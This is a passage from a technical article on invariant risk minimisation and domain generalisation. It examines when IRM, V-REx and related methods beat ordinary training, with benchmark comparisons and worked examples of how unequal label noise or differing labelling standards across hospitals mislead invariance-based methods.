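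Adding more environments in which the colour disagrees less than 28% of the time does not help, because linear IRM still chooses the same predictor. A larger λ makes the result worse, since it moves the solution from ERM towards linear IRM. The failure was milder in experiments with neural networks. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on test loss in the original Colored MNIST, and the two performed about equally on the altered version.

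Full IRM can also select a poor predictor when several invariant predictors exist. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each have a stable relation to the label, but no invariant predictor can use both. A predictor using the first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. One using the second has a slightly lower loss in the training environments, so IRM selects it. In other environments, the second feature keeps the same relation to the label but almost always takes an uninformative value, so the predictor's loss rises towards 0.50, no better than always predicting zero.

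IRM can also fail because data are limited. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes it as doubly underspecified, because developers observe only some environments and only finitely many examples from each. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling error by shifting the disagreement rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point. Linear IRM had found the invariant predictor at the exact rates, but after the shift it predicted zero for every input. IRMv1 with a finite λ can tolerate small discrepancies, but λ would then have to grow at a suitable rate as the amount of data increases. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

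Researchers have proposed repairs for particular failures. MRI, the mirror image of IRM proposed by Huh and Baidya, addresses the cancelling errors. Its practical version requires E_e[f(X)·Y] to be equal across environments. In linear problems, this removes every spurious feature if there are more suitably varied environments than spurious dimensions. It assumes that label frequencies are stable. An information bottleneck targets spurious features that survive alongside adequate invariant ones by limiting how much of the input the representation can retain. Extrapolation addresses training environments that are too similar. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) penalises the worst case over exaggerated mixtures of the environments, where some environments can have negative weight. However, when labels are noisy, this penalty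 stays above zero even for the invariant predictor.

### Which way the causation runs

In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, label frequencies never change, so it does not matter whether the label causes the invariant features or the features cause the label. When frequencies do change, the direction of causation matters, as in the earlier experiments with shape and colour.

Wang and Veitch consider hidden factors that affect the input but not the label, such as the lighting in a clinic where nurses photograph patients' retinas. These factors are associated with the label through a common cause, and the strength of that association varies between environments. Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal structure fit this description. The table shows what each family implies for a representation Φ that the hidden factors do not affect.

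| Causal structure | Example | What stays the same | Consequence for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label causes the features (anticausal) | Detecting eye disease from a photograph of the retina | P(Φ given Y) | Error can grow only as far as label frequencies change |
| The inputs include causes and effects of the label | Predicting disease from many medical tests | P(Y given Φ) | The same classifier is best everywhere |
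| The common cause affects the label, and the inputs do not result from it | Predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful | P(Φ) | No general guarantee |

IRM therefore suits the medical tests, and conditional feature matching suits the retina photographs. With the photographs, the overall error rate still depends on the share of patients who are sick, but developers can calculate it. Suppose a classifier built on a suitable representation misses 20% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients are sick, its overall error rate is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 6.5%. At a clinic where 30% are sick, the rate is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 9.5%.

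The review example is harder because upbeat people may write differently and also judge reviews more generously, and this link may be stronger for books than for electronics. Removing the writer's mood from the representation does not guarantee a stable predictor, because the remaining text can still relate to the label differently across products. Even if one fixed rule turns a reader's reaction into a label, the reactions may differ.

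Data augmentation depends less on the causal structure. A developer who can generate every version of an image that leaves the label unchanged, such as every level of lighting, can train the model to give them all the same representation. Wang and Veitch prove that this recovers the best unaffected predictor in all three cases. In practice, nobody can list every such change, and some edits that look harmless alter the label, as changing a bird's colour may turn it into another species.

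### How many domains and samples suffice

The number of environments needed depends heavily on the theory's assumptions. Kamath and colleagues consider families of environments described by a few parameters, such as how often colour disagrees with the label. If inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters, two environments almost always suffice for full IRM to find the predictors that are invariant across the whole family. An analytic function's behaviour in a small region fixes its behaviour everywhere. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the pattern can change outside the range they cover. Two environments can be enough because finite inputs allow only finitely many distinct representations, so a learner cannot fine-tune a combination to fit the training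 environments, as it could with brightness and contrast.

For continuous data, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much the environments differ by a number γ. It reflects how far the average spurious features move between environments when the invariant features are held fixed. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, the number of samples needed from each environment is proportional to

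k(d − k) / (E·γ²),

where d is the total number of dimensions and k the number of invariant ones. Doubling the number of environments halves the samples needed from each, while doubling γ cuts them to a quarter. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

However, the formula assumes that the environments differ along every spurious direction. The differences between E environments span at most E − 1 directions, so there must still be more environments than spurious dimensions, as Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Greater diversity among the environments reduces the amount of data needed, but it cannot reveal a spurious direction along which they never differ.

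Zhou and colleagues also identify a computational obstacle. They construct problems with only two environments in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a moderate amount of data. Any fast algorithm that did the same would also solve a search problem they assume to be hard. This is a worst-case result and depends on that assumption, but it means that practical algorithms may fail to find the invariant direction even when there is enough data to identify it.

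*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) assumes that domains are drawn at random from some population and that a single classifier has acceptable error, say below 30%, in all of them. It makes no causal assumptions. The learner sees a sample of domains and picks the classifier whose worst error across them is lowest. The goal is acceptable error in all but a small share of future domains.

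The number of domains needed depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of domains for which, however one splits the set in two, some available classifier does well on one part and badly on the other. It is at most about D·log(1/α), where α is the margin between doing well and doing badly, and D is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the flexibility of a family of classifiers. This bound can be very large for a neural network, but the number of domains actually needed is much smaller if the domains resemble one another. The guarantee is narrower than IRM's because it covers only new domains from the same population, not a domain in which a correlation reverses for the first time.

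More labels cannot replace missing domains. The analysis by Dwork and colleagues relies on accurate error estimates in every observed domain, so the total number of labels grows with the number of domains. *Rural Readiness* (2026) reduces that total by accepting poor performance in a somewhat larger share of future domains, but it still requires enough observed domains. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) proposes a law in which the number of samples needed per domain falls towards a fixed minimum as domains are added. The proof assumes that a classifier trained on pooled data fits the domains at least as well as each domain's own best classifier. This holds only if one classifier is best in every domain, so the law remains unproven for domains that need different classifiers.

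### When ordinary training comes close

Diverse data can also make a special method unnecessary. Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that large differences between training domains push ERM itself towards the invariant predictor.

Their main example has the same structure as the clinics example, where dust exposure causes lung damage, which causes coughing. The noise in damage has variance 1 everywhere. The noise in coughing has variances of 1, 2 and 3 across a small collection of clinics, and 1 to 30 across a larger one. If c is the average variance of the coughing noise, a regression on the pooled data gives coughing a weight of 1/(1 + c). That is 33% in the small collection and 6% in the larger one, where its predictions depend almost entirely on exposure.

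The example does not show that diversity alone causes the improvement. Thirty clinics that all had a coughing variance of 15.5 would produce the same 6%, because coughing loses its weight when it is a poor predictor on average. Zheng and Teng's experiment on Colored MNIST could have the same explanation. They compared the usual training environments with a pair in which colour matches the label 90% and 50% of the time. In that pair, colour matches the label 70% of the time on average and the digit 75%, so ERM should already favour the digit.

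Adding environments does not always help ERM in this way. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) simulated data from five environments and added them to the training set one at a time. The invariant method improved as environments were added, while a regression on the pooled data improved little. When there was only one invariant variable, the invariant method was unreliable with two identical environments, no matter how many samples they contained. Adding a third, different environment helped it identify the right variable more often.

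IRMv1 can therefore improve most on ERM when a spurious feature predicts the label well on average but noticeably less well in some environments than in others. If the feature is weak on average, ERM is unlikely to rely on it much. If it works almost equally well everywhere, the penalty for using it is small. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that a very low training loss guarantees a small IRMv1 penalty, whichever features produced that loss. A large network that can fit its training data almost perfectly may therefore incur little penalty while relying on spurious features.

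## Do the methods beat ordinary training when labels are stable?

In most domain generalisation benchmarks, labels mean the same thing in every environment. A dog is labelled "dog" in both photographs and sketches, so one classifier could in principle handle both. Even so, invariant methods have rarely beaten well-tuned ERM on these benchmarks. Their clear gains come mostly from tests with a strong spurious feature that the designers built in or knew about.

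### The DomainBed comparison

Before 2020, researchers tested each new method with their own choice of datasets, networks and tuning, which made results hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to run ERM and eight other methods under the same conditions on seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are altered collections of digits. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and Terra Incognita has wildlife pictures from automatic cameras at four locations. VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet combine images from different collections or in different styles. Each run trains a model on all but one of a dataset's domains and tests it on the remaining one.

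Most methods have settings, such as IRM's λ, that a developer must choose without data from the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing them. The first picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the omitted domains. The third, called the "oracle", uses labelled examples from the test domain, which a developer would not have. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

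| Selection rule | ERM, average accuracy | IRM, average accuracy | Best method, average accuracy | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave out one training domain | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD, a feature-matching method) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

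Under every rule, the best average was within one percentage point of ERM's. ERM also beat earlier published results. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best previous method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was due to their larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and say the same techniques might also improve other methods.

IRM's small lead over ERM under the oracle rule, which allows tuning on test data for both methods, comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM averages 70.7%.

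Later benchmarks use more realistic data. WILDS covers ten applications, including satellite images, tissue slides from several hospitals and product reviews by people with different rating habits. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the main result from WILDS is that even methods that excel on synthetic tasks still perform much worse under natural shifts.

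The pattern extends beyond images. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, compared ERM with twelve other training objectives on data from phone motion sensors. The domains were different datasets or positions of the phone on the body. Across more than 410,000 experiments, the alternatives rarely beat ERM consistently. Changing the network's architecture gave clearer gains than any other single change.

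### Stronger baselines and pretrained features

ERM has improved since DomainBed. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) kept the objective but changed the training procedure. It trained the network until accuracy on held-out data stopped improving, then retrained it on all the data, including the held-out part. It also started from better pretrained weights, trained the new final layer before the rest of the network, and averaged the network's weights during training.

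On five of the DomainBed datasets, with the same type of network as before, these changes raised average accuracy from 64.2% to 68.9%. Adding CORAL to the original ERM raised it only to 64.5%, and domain-adversarial training lowered it to 62.6%. With a vision transformer, a more modern network, ERM scored 61.1% and ERM++ scored 78.6%. Some of these gains may come from the better starting weights, but none requires a penalty that compares domains.

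Good starting weights matter because most current methods fine-tune a network already trained on a vast number of images. One such network, CLIP, learns to match images with their captions. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a CLIP model matched each test image to its correct label before fine-tuning. They compared methods on well-matched and poorly matched images. One of the methods, CLIPood, keeps the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one.

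| Test images | CLIP without fine-tuning | ERM | CORAL | CLIPood | Trained on all domains, including the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched before fine-tuning | 79.0% | 71.1% | 70.6% | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| Poorly matched before fine-tuning | 48.1% | 47.0% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 75.8% |
| Full benchmark | 71.5% | 65.5% | 65.0% | 78.1% | 86.8% |

CORAL does slightly worse than ERM in every row. ERM does worse than CLIP without fine-tuning, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning damaged useful features in the pretrained network. CLIPood gains 12.6 points over ERM on the full benchmark by preserving those features. The poorly matched images may also be harder to classify, since they tend to show smaller objects and even a model trained on every domain misclassifies a quarter of them. But the results fit the view that recent progress comes largely from pretraining.

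Pretraining leaves almost no room for improvement on PACS. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) froze a large CLIP model and trained only a linear classifier on its features, pooling three image styles and testing on the fourth. Pooled ERM reached 98.6%, matching the best specialised method they cite. Giving the classifier the style of each image made no difference with CLIP, but it raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small version of DINOv2, a network pretrained without captions.

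The test domain behind these scores may also not be new to the model. A model pretrained on many sketches can be familiar with them even when its developer removes sketches from the fine-tuning data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the DomainBed protocol for not addressing pretrained weights and warns that information about the test domain can leak into the evaluation.

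### Where special methods win

Gains over ERM are most reliable when a spurious feature is strong in training and misleading at test. With oracle tuning, IRM beats ERM by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that its method improved accuracy over ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, by 49.5% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which gender is the misleading clue, and by 6.6% on Colored MNIST. However, the method uses domain adaptation and had access to a small amount of unlabelled data from the test domain. Most of the other methods in the comparison did poorly, and some did worse than ERM.

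Datasets such as Waterbirds often label the spurious feature too. Developers can then divide the images into groups, such as water birds photographed on land, and use Group DRO to minimise the loss in the worst group. These group labels give the method much more information than environment labels, such as the hospital each image came from. Qiao and Low (2024) point out in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that group labels are generally harder to obtain.

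Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) report improvements of up to 30 points over earlier methods on benchmarks that include Colored MNIST and two WILDS datasets. Their method reached 93.3% on Camelyon17, one of the WILDS datasets, in which a model must detect tumours in images of lymph-node tissue from a new hospital. On PACS it reached 85.6%, no better than ERM's 85.7% in DomainBed.

### Where the errors arise

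A low test score does not reveal which part of a model failed. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separated the possible causes by measuring four error rates:

1. the model's error on the training domains;
2. the test-domain error of a new linear classifier, trained on the model's features with labels from the test domains;
3. the test-domain error of one linear classifier trained on labelled features from the training and test domains together;
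4. the model's own error on the test domains.

Suppose these rates are 2%, 10%, 15% and 30%. The 2% rate means the model fits its training data well. The rise from 2% to 10% means its features separate the classes less well in the new domains. The next 5 points arise because no single classifier suits both old and new domains. The last 15 points are avoidable in principle, because a better classifier for the same features exists but training did not find it.

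Galstyan and colleagues applied this analysis to a variant of Colored MNIST in which each domain assigns its own arbitrary colours to the digits. Most methods made the training domains indistinguishable, but unseen domains still looked different from them. The total error was usually above 80%. The features separated the digits within each domain, so the errors came from the later stages. One method, which penalises statistical dependence between features and domains, reduced the total error to 9% at the right penalty strength. Stronger penalties destroyed useful information and raised the training error.

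On Camelyon17, by contrast, the largest source of error among the models that performed well was that their features separated tumour from healthy tissue less well at the unseen hospital. Features from different hospitals became more alike as training continued, even under ERM, but this did not reliably improve accuracy at the unseen hospital.

Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network pretrained on general photographs and trained only a linear classifier on top. With ERM, the error at the test hospital was 7.0%, compared with 28.7% for an ERM network trained from scratch. This almost matches the accuracy that Robey and colleagues report for their specialised method. On the same frozen features, the error was 7.8% for Group DRO and 8.1% for IRM. The two ERM models used different architectures and there was only one test hospital, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other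 settings. Galstyan and colleagues say they do not know whether making the hospitals look alike caused the loss of useful features.

### Label noise that is the same everywhere

Labels can be wrong even when the supervision doesn't change. If annotators in every environment flip the correct label with the same probability η, a feature with a stable relation to the correct label also has a stable relation to the recorded one, so IRM's condition still holds. But Qiao and Low found that such noise can push ERM towards spurious features when training data are limited.

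Their analysis concerns a model flexible enough to fit every training example, if necessary by memorising it. Let n be the number of examples and γ the share in which the spurious feature agrees with the correct label. A classifier based on invariant features must memorise only the nη examples with flipped labels. One based on the spurious feature must memorise every example in which that feature disagrees with the recorded label. The difference is

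n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η).

With 1,000 examples, γ = 99% and no noise, the spurious classifier must memorise 10 examples and the invariant one none. At 25% noise, they must memorise 255 and 250, so the invariant classifier's advantage falls from 10 examples to 5. Memorising examples and using features both require weights, and ordinary training tends towards the solution with the smallest weights overall. If the invariant features need larger weights than the spurious ones, as Qiao and Low assume, the smaller advantage may no longer offset them. Collecting more data restores the advantage, since it grows with the number of examples.

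In a simulation with 1,000 examples and γ = 99%, ERM classified the minority examples, where the spurious feature was misleading, almost perfectly without noise, but its error on them rose steadily as noise increased. IRM, V-REx and Group DRO resisted noise better in synthetic tests. When Qiao and Low added noise to real datasets, however, they found no clear evidence that this resistance made the methods more accurate than ERM. They conjecture that spurious correlations harm ERM less in practice than in theory.

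### Explanations for the weak record

Zhu and colleagues attribute ERM's strong performance to the existence of a "universal Bayes classifier", a single rule that picks the most likely label in every domain. When one exists, pooled training can learn it given enough data and a flexible enough model, so domain information cannot improve on the result. Colored MNIST, the DomainBed dataset on which IRM can outperform ERM, has no such rule because the link between colour and label reverses at test.

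Even when a universal rule exists, ERM may not find it from a few domains. In the CLIP comparison by Teterwak and colleagues, ERM scored 39.0% on Terra Incognita when tested on a new camera location, while a model trained on all the locations scored 92.4%. Part of this gap may come from the second model learning which animals are common at each location. The gap still leaves clear room for a better method, but CORAL scored only 39.6%.

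Invariant methods may not fill that gap because they have too few training environments. Models for PACS and Terra Incognita train on only three domains at a time, which is probably too few for IRM under the theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The choice of environments also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) added a training environment to Colored MNIST. When colour in the new environment was correlated with the label in the same direction as before, but more weakly, accuracy in the worst domain stayed far below the median. When the correlation was reversed, accuracy in the worst domain nearly matched the median. However, this may be because the reversed environment made colour a weaker predictor on average.

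Tuning is another obstacle, as IRM's scores on Colored MNIST show. Napoli and Borin compared the checkpoint selected using data from the training domains with the best checkpoint available. The selected checkpoint achieved 53% of the possible improvement when the test domain was a new dataset, and 26% when it was a new phone position. But tuning cannot fully explain how the methods compare with ordinary training, because ERM still beat IRM on average across DomainBed's other six datasets under the oracle rule.

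Selecting models by accuracy on the training domains also assumes that models with higher accuracy there will be more accurate on other domains. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found cases of the reverse on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. In those cases, selecting the model with the highest training-domain accuracy can mean passing over one that is more accurate on new domains.

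### Are the benchmarks misspecified?

Defenders of invariant methods can reply that the benchmarks do not test what the methods are for. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They base it on a pattern called "accuracy on the line", in which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy on the test domain. Most popular benchmarks show this pattern.

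When a spurious feature is harmful, models with higher training accuracy should have lower test accuracy. On Colored MNIST, for example, a model that uses the digit instead of the colour does worse in training but better at test. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore conclude that a benchmark with a strong positive correlation between training and test accuracy does not contain the shifts that would reveal reliance on spurious features. ERM's success on such a benchmark is weak evidence of how well it would perform under those shifts.

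Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes one such setting. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis, so it could miss the untreated patients who most need to be diagnosed. The final abstract of the misspecification paper recommends building benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change such correlations.

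Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a dataset can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain large groups of examples on which better models do worse. Accuracy on the line in most real datasets would therefore not by itself show that harmful spurious correlations are rare. They trained up to several thousand models per dataset and searched the test domain for such groups. To guard against chance patterns, they measured the final correlations on models not used in the search.

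In one experiment, models learned to recognise chest X-rays with no abnormal findings from four collections of films and were tested on a fifth. The models' training and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 across all the test films, but −0.60 within a group of 55,000, about 77% of the total. The correlation stayed positive in random groups of films. In other datasets, the largest group with a clearly negative correlation made up about half of the examples in a collection of online comments, but only 6% in PACS.

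These findings weaken the case that ERM is enough, especially in medicine, but they do not show that an invariant method would do better on the affected examples. A negative correlation can also have other causes. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can produce one. A difference in labelling could too. If some films in the fifth X-ray collection were labelled under a stricter standard for "no finding", the models that had best learned the original standard would score worst on them, even without relying on any spurious feature.

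## What does a change of supervision do to the invariance condition?

Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper on IRM with an imagined conversation between two graduate students. One argues that most supervised learning predicts human annotations. Annotators produce a label by looking at the image, so the image causes the label. If the annotation process is close to deterministic and all environments share it, the average label for a given image is the same in every environment. The other replies that ordinary training should then work well too.

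The argument needs the labelling process to be shared as well as nearly deterministic. Two hospitals can each follow a coding manual exactly and still label the same film differently because their manuals differ. The formal theory also excludes this case, since it requires the average label, given its direct causes, to stay fixed. Arjovsky and colleagues note that prediction becomes impossible if the rule producing the label can change arbitrarily. Smaller changes leave prediction possible but can still mislead an invariant method.

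### How unequal noise makes the wrong feature look stable

Kamath and colleagues' two-bit version of Colored MNIST keeps the link between digit and label fixed and varies the link between colour and label. Swapping the roles of digit and colour gives a simple model of a change in supervision.

Suppose the true target is whether a digit is 5 to 9, which is true of half the digits. Annotators record the wrong class 10% of the time in environment A and 30% of the time in environment B. Each digit's colour matches the recorded label 80% of the time in both environments, whether or not that label is correct, much as a treatment might follow a mistaken diagnosis.

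| What the model knows | Chance of label 1, environment A | Chance of label 1, environment B |
|---|---|---|
| The digit is 5 to 9 | 90% | 70% |
| The image is red | 80% | 80% |
| The digit is 5 to 9 and the image is red | 97% | 90% |
| The digit is 5 to 9 and the image is green | 69% | 37% |

IRM looks for a representation that gives each label the same probability in both environments. Colour is the only informative representation that meets this condition, so IRM keeps the colour and discards the digit.

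IRMv1 reaches the same answer if the prediction is a weighted sum of the two features. Code the label, digit and colour as +1 or −1, and let a be the digit's weight and b the colour's. With squared error, the penalty is zero in both environments when

a² + b² + 0.96ab = 0.8a + 0.6b and

a² + b² + 0.48ab = 0.4a + 0.6b.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a(0.48b − 0.4) = 0. If a is not zero, b must be 5/6, but then a² would have to be negative. So a is 0, and b is either 0 or 0.6. The risk term is lower at b = 0.6, which gives a predictor based on colour alone.

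Now suppose that in deployment colour matches the label only 10% of the time, while annotators err 10% of the time, as in environment A. The colour rule is then right 10% of the time and the digit rule 90%. In the pooled training data, the digit and the colour are each right 80% of the time, and when they disagree, the two labels are equally likely. If ERM breaks these ties at random, its accuracy in deployment is 50%. IRM's accuracy is 10%, much worse than that of the method it was meant to improve on.

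V-REx and conditional feature matching make the same choice. V-REx selects colour because the colour rule has a 20% error rate in both environments, while the digit rule's error rate is 10% in one and 30% in the other. Conditional feature matching rejects the digit, which agrees with the recorded label at different rates in the two environments, and accepts the colour. Invariant causal prediction is more conservative and returns no variables. It accepts the set containing only colour, but it also accepts the empty set, because half the labels are positive in both environments, and it returns only variables found in every accepted set.

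The best yes-or-no rule based on the digit is the same in both environments, because a digit from 5 to 9 makes label 1 more likely than label 0 whether the chance is 90% or 70%. IRM rejects the digit because squared error and cross-entropy also depend on how accurate the predicted probabilities are, and the correct probabilities differ between the environments. If IRM only counted mistakes, the digit would satisfy the invariance condition. But so would the colour, and each makes mistakes on 20% of the training examples on average, so the training data would still give no reason to prefer the digit.

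With correct labels, IRM would have correctly selected the digit, which determines the true class in both environments, whereas the colour matches that class 74% of the time in A and 62% in B. The noise made the colour look like the stable feature instead.

This problem extends beyond digits. If a feature indicates true class 1 with the same probability q in every environment, then by the earlier formula for flipped labels, it indicates recorded label 1 with probability η + (1 − 2η)·q, where η is the flip rate. If η varies between environments, so does this probability, unless q is one half and the feature is uninformative about the class. Every informative feature with a stable link to the true target therefore fails IRM's test.

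Adding environments, the usual remedy, does not help here. A third environment in which colour matched the label 60% of the time would show that colour is unstable, but the digit would still fail the invariance condition. No informative representation would remain, so IRM would give even odds for every image.

### Noise that averages out

A change of supervision is less of a problem for IRM when the labels are numerical. Suppose two hospitals measure the same quantity with different instruments, whose errors average zero for every patient but vary more at one hospital. The average reading for a given patient is the same at both hospitals, so IRM's condition still holds.

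A label that is 0 or 1 cannot become noisier in this way. If a share p of the labels is 1, their average is p and their variance is p(1 − p), so the variance cannot change while the average stays fixed.

V-REx's condition, equal risks, fails even for noise that averages zero. Suppose the instrument's error has a variance of 1 at hospital A and 4 at hospital B. The input X equals the true quantity, averages zero at both, and has a variance of 4 at A and 1 at B. If the model predicts c·X, its average squared errors are

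4(1 − c)² + 1 at A and (1 − c)² + 4 at B.

The perfect predictor, c = 1, has risks of 1 and 4. The risks are equal only when c is 0 or 2, where both are 5. A strong V-REx penalty therefore replaces a perfect predictor with one that ignores the input or doubles it. But if X had the same distribution at both hospitals, the gap between the risks would be 3 for every c, and the penalty would not affect the choice of c.

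Noise in the inputs causes a related problem. In *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024) added noise to both features in a two-bit problem, with a different average and spread in each environment. Under the strongest penalties, IRMv1 and V-REx both predicted zero for every input. Their alternative, ICorr, requires the covariance between prediction and label to be the same in every environment. Input noise that is independent of the label does not affect this covariance, and ICorr recovered the invariant predictor.

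Flipped labels do affect ICorr, however. In the unequal-noise example, the digit's covariance with the label is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, while the colour's is 0.6 in both, so ICorr would select the colour as well.

### A different threshold or definition

Suppose two hospitals see the same mix of films, with severity spread evenly from 0 to 10. Hospital A records pneumonia above severity 3 and hospital B above severity 5, both without any randomness. A therefore labels 70% of films positive and B labels 50%, and they disagree on every film between 3 and 5.

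No representation of these films can satisfy IRM's condition. The films are the same at both hospitals, so if the average label matched for every value of the representation, the overall averages would match too, and they don't. Even a constant prediction fails, because the best constant is 0.7 at A and 0.5 at B.

IRMv1 still has a solution, because its penalty is weaker than IRM's condition. With squared error and pneumonia coded as 1, the lowest-risk solution predicts 1 above severity 5 and 0 below, which is B's standard. If the developer codes clear films as 1 instead, the same calculation gives A's standard. An arbitrary coding choice therefore determines which diagnostic standard the model follows. ERM and V-REx both predict 0.5 for the disputed films, which at least reflects the disagreement.

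A new definition can also change how much each finding counts. In *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023) studied labels that are weighted sums of several features, where one weight is the same in every environment and the others vary. They prove that if the varying weights are all zero in at least one training environment, a predictor that exactly satisfies IRMv1's constraint keeps only the feature with the fixed weight.

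For example, suppose three hospitals score severity by adding up findings. All three give lung opacity the same weight. Two give inflammation a weight of 1, and the third gives it a weight of 0. If inflammation is independent of opacity and has a variance of 1, a model that gives it weight v has an extra squared error of (1 − v)² at the first two hospitals and v² at the third. The last column of the table shows what would happen at a new hospital that subtracted inflammation from the score.

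| Method | Weight on inflammation | Average extra error at the three hospitals | Extra error at a hospital with weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| V-REx | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| ERM | 0.67 | 0.22 | 2.78 |

IRM protects best against the reversal, but it does so by ignoring a finding that two of the three hospitals use. If new hospitals resemble the old ones, ERM is the better choice. Choraria and colleagues also expect ERM to beat IRM in this simplified setting, but they warn that ERM may rely on spurious features when the data contain them. They propose seeking invariance within groups of similar environments.

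### A change that appears only in deployment

If all the training hospitals label in the same way and only the new one differs, no training method can detect the difference. The new hospital might follow the old labelling rule, or it might reverse every label. The training data are the same in both cases, so a given method produces the same model. Its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. A developer can rule out such a reversal only by assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* makes the same point about domain generalisation as a whole, noting that no method can generalise to arbitrary new domains.

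A more realistic change does less damage. If every training hospital uses the threshold of 3 and the new one uses 5, a model that has perfectly learned the old rule disagrees with the new hospital's records on 20% of films. This matters if the model is supposed to predict what the new hospital will record. But if the goal is to detect disease, and the old threshold identified it correctly, the model is still right about every film, even though its measured accuracy has fallen.

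The next table summarises these cases for features whose relation to the true target is stable, assuming that only the labelling differs between environments.

| Change of supervision | IRM | V-REx | Conditional feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the same error rate everywhere | Condition holds | Condition holds | Condition holds |
| Different rates of flipped labels | Fails for every informative feature | Fails; the penalty favours less confident predictions | Fails |
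| Numerical noise with mean zero and unequal variance | Condition holds | Fails; predictions suffer if the inputs differ too | Fails |
| Different threshold, or a constant offset in a numerical label | No representation passes | Accepts a compromise between the standards | Fails |
| Different weights on the findings | Drops findings whose weights vary | Accepts a compromise between the weights | Fails even for findings whose weights are fixed |
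| Any change that appears only in deployment | No warning in training | No warning in training | No warning in training |

### The limit on predictors that see only the input

All these methods use environment labels during training, but the trained model receives only the input. This domain-agnostic predictor must therefore give the same answer for the same sentence or film, regardless of who labels it. Zhu and colleagues calculated how much this restriction worsens predictions when the best answer depends on the labeller.

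They compare it with a domain-informed predictor, which also receives metadata M about the environment, such as an annotator's age and region. Domain-informed ERM is ordinary training with this extra input. It minimises the average of

loss(Y, f(X, M))

over the training data, whereas pooled ERM minimises the average of loss(Y, f(X)). The comparison concerns the lowest error rate that each kind of predictor could achieve with unlimited data, averaged over new domains from the same population as the training domains.

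The result depends on two quantities:

- γ measures how clear-cut the labels are once the metadata are known. For every input and every value of the metadata, the most likely label must be more probable than the runner-up by at least γ.
- ε measures how often the metadata change the answer. Pick an input at random, then independently draw two values of the metadata that could accompany it. The best predictions for the two must differ with probability at least ε.

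Zhu and colleagues prove that

lowest domain-agnostic error − lowest domain-informed error ≥ γε/2.

The proof starts with a fixed input and metadata value. If the domain-agnostic predictor gives a different answer from the best domain-informed one, its chance of being right is lower by at least γ. The gap in error is therefore at least γ times the probability that the two predictors disagree.

The second step shows that this probability is at least ε/2. The domain-agnostic predictor must assign a single label to each input. If two draws of the metadata give different labels, at least one of those labels differs from the predictor's. The probability that the two draws give different labels is therefore at most twice the probability that a single draw gives a label different from the predictor's. Averaging over inputs gives the ε/2 bound. Since this holds for any choice of label, the bound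 applies to IRM, V-REx, Group DRO and every other method whose final model takes only the input.

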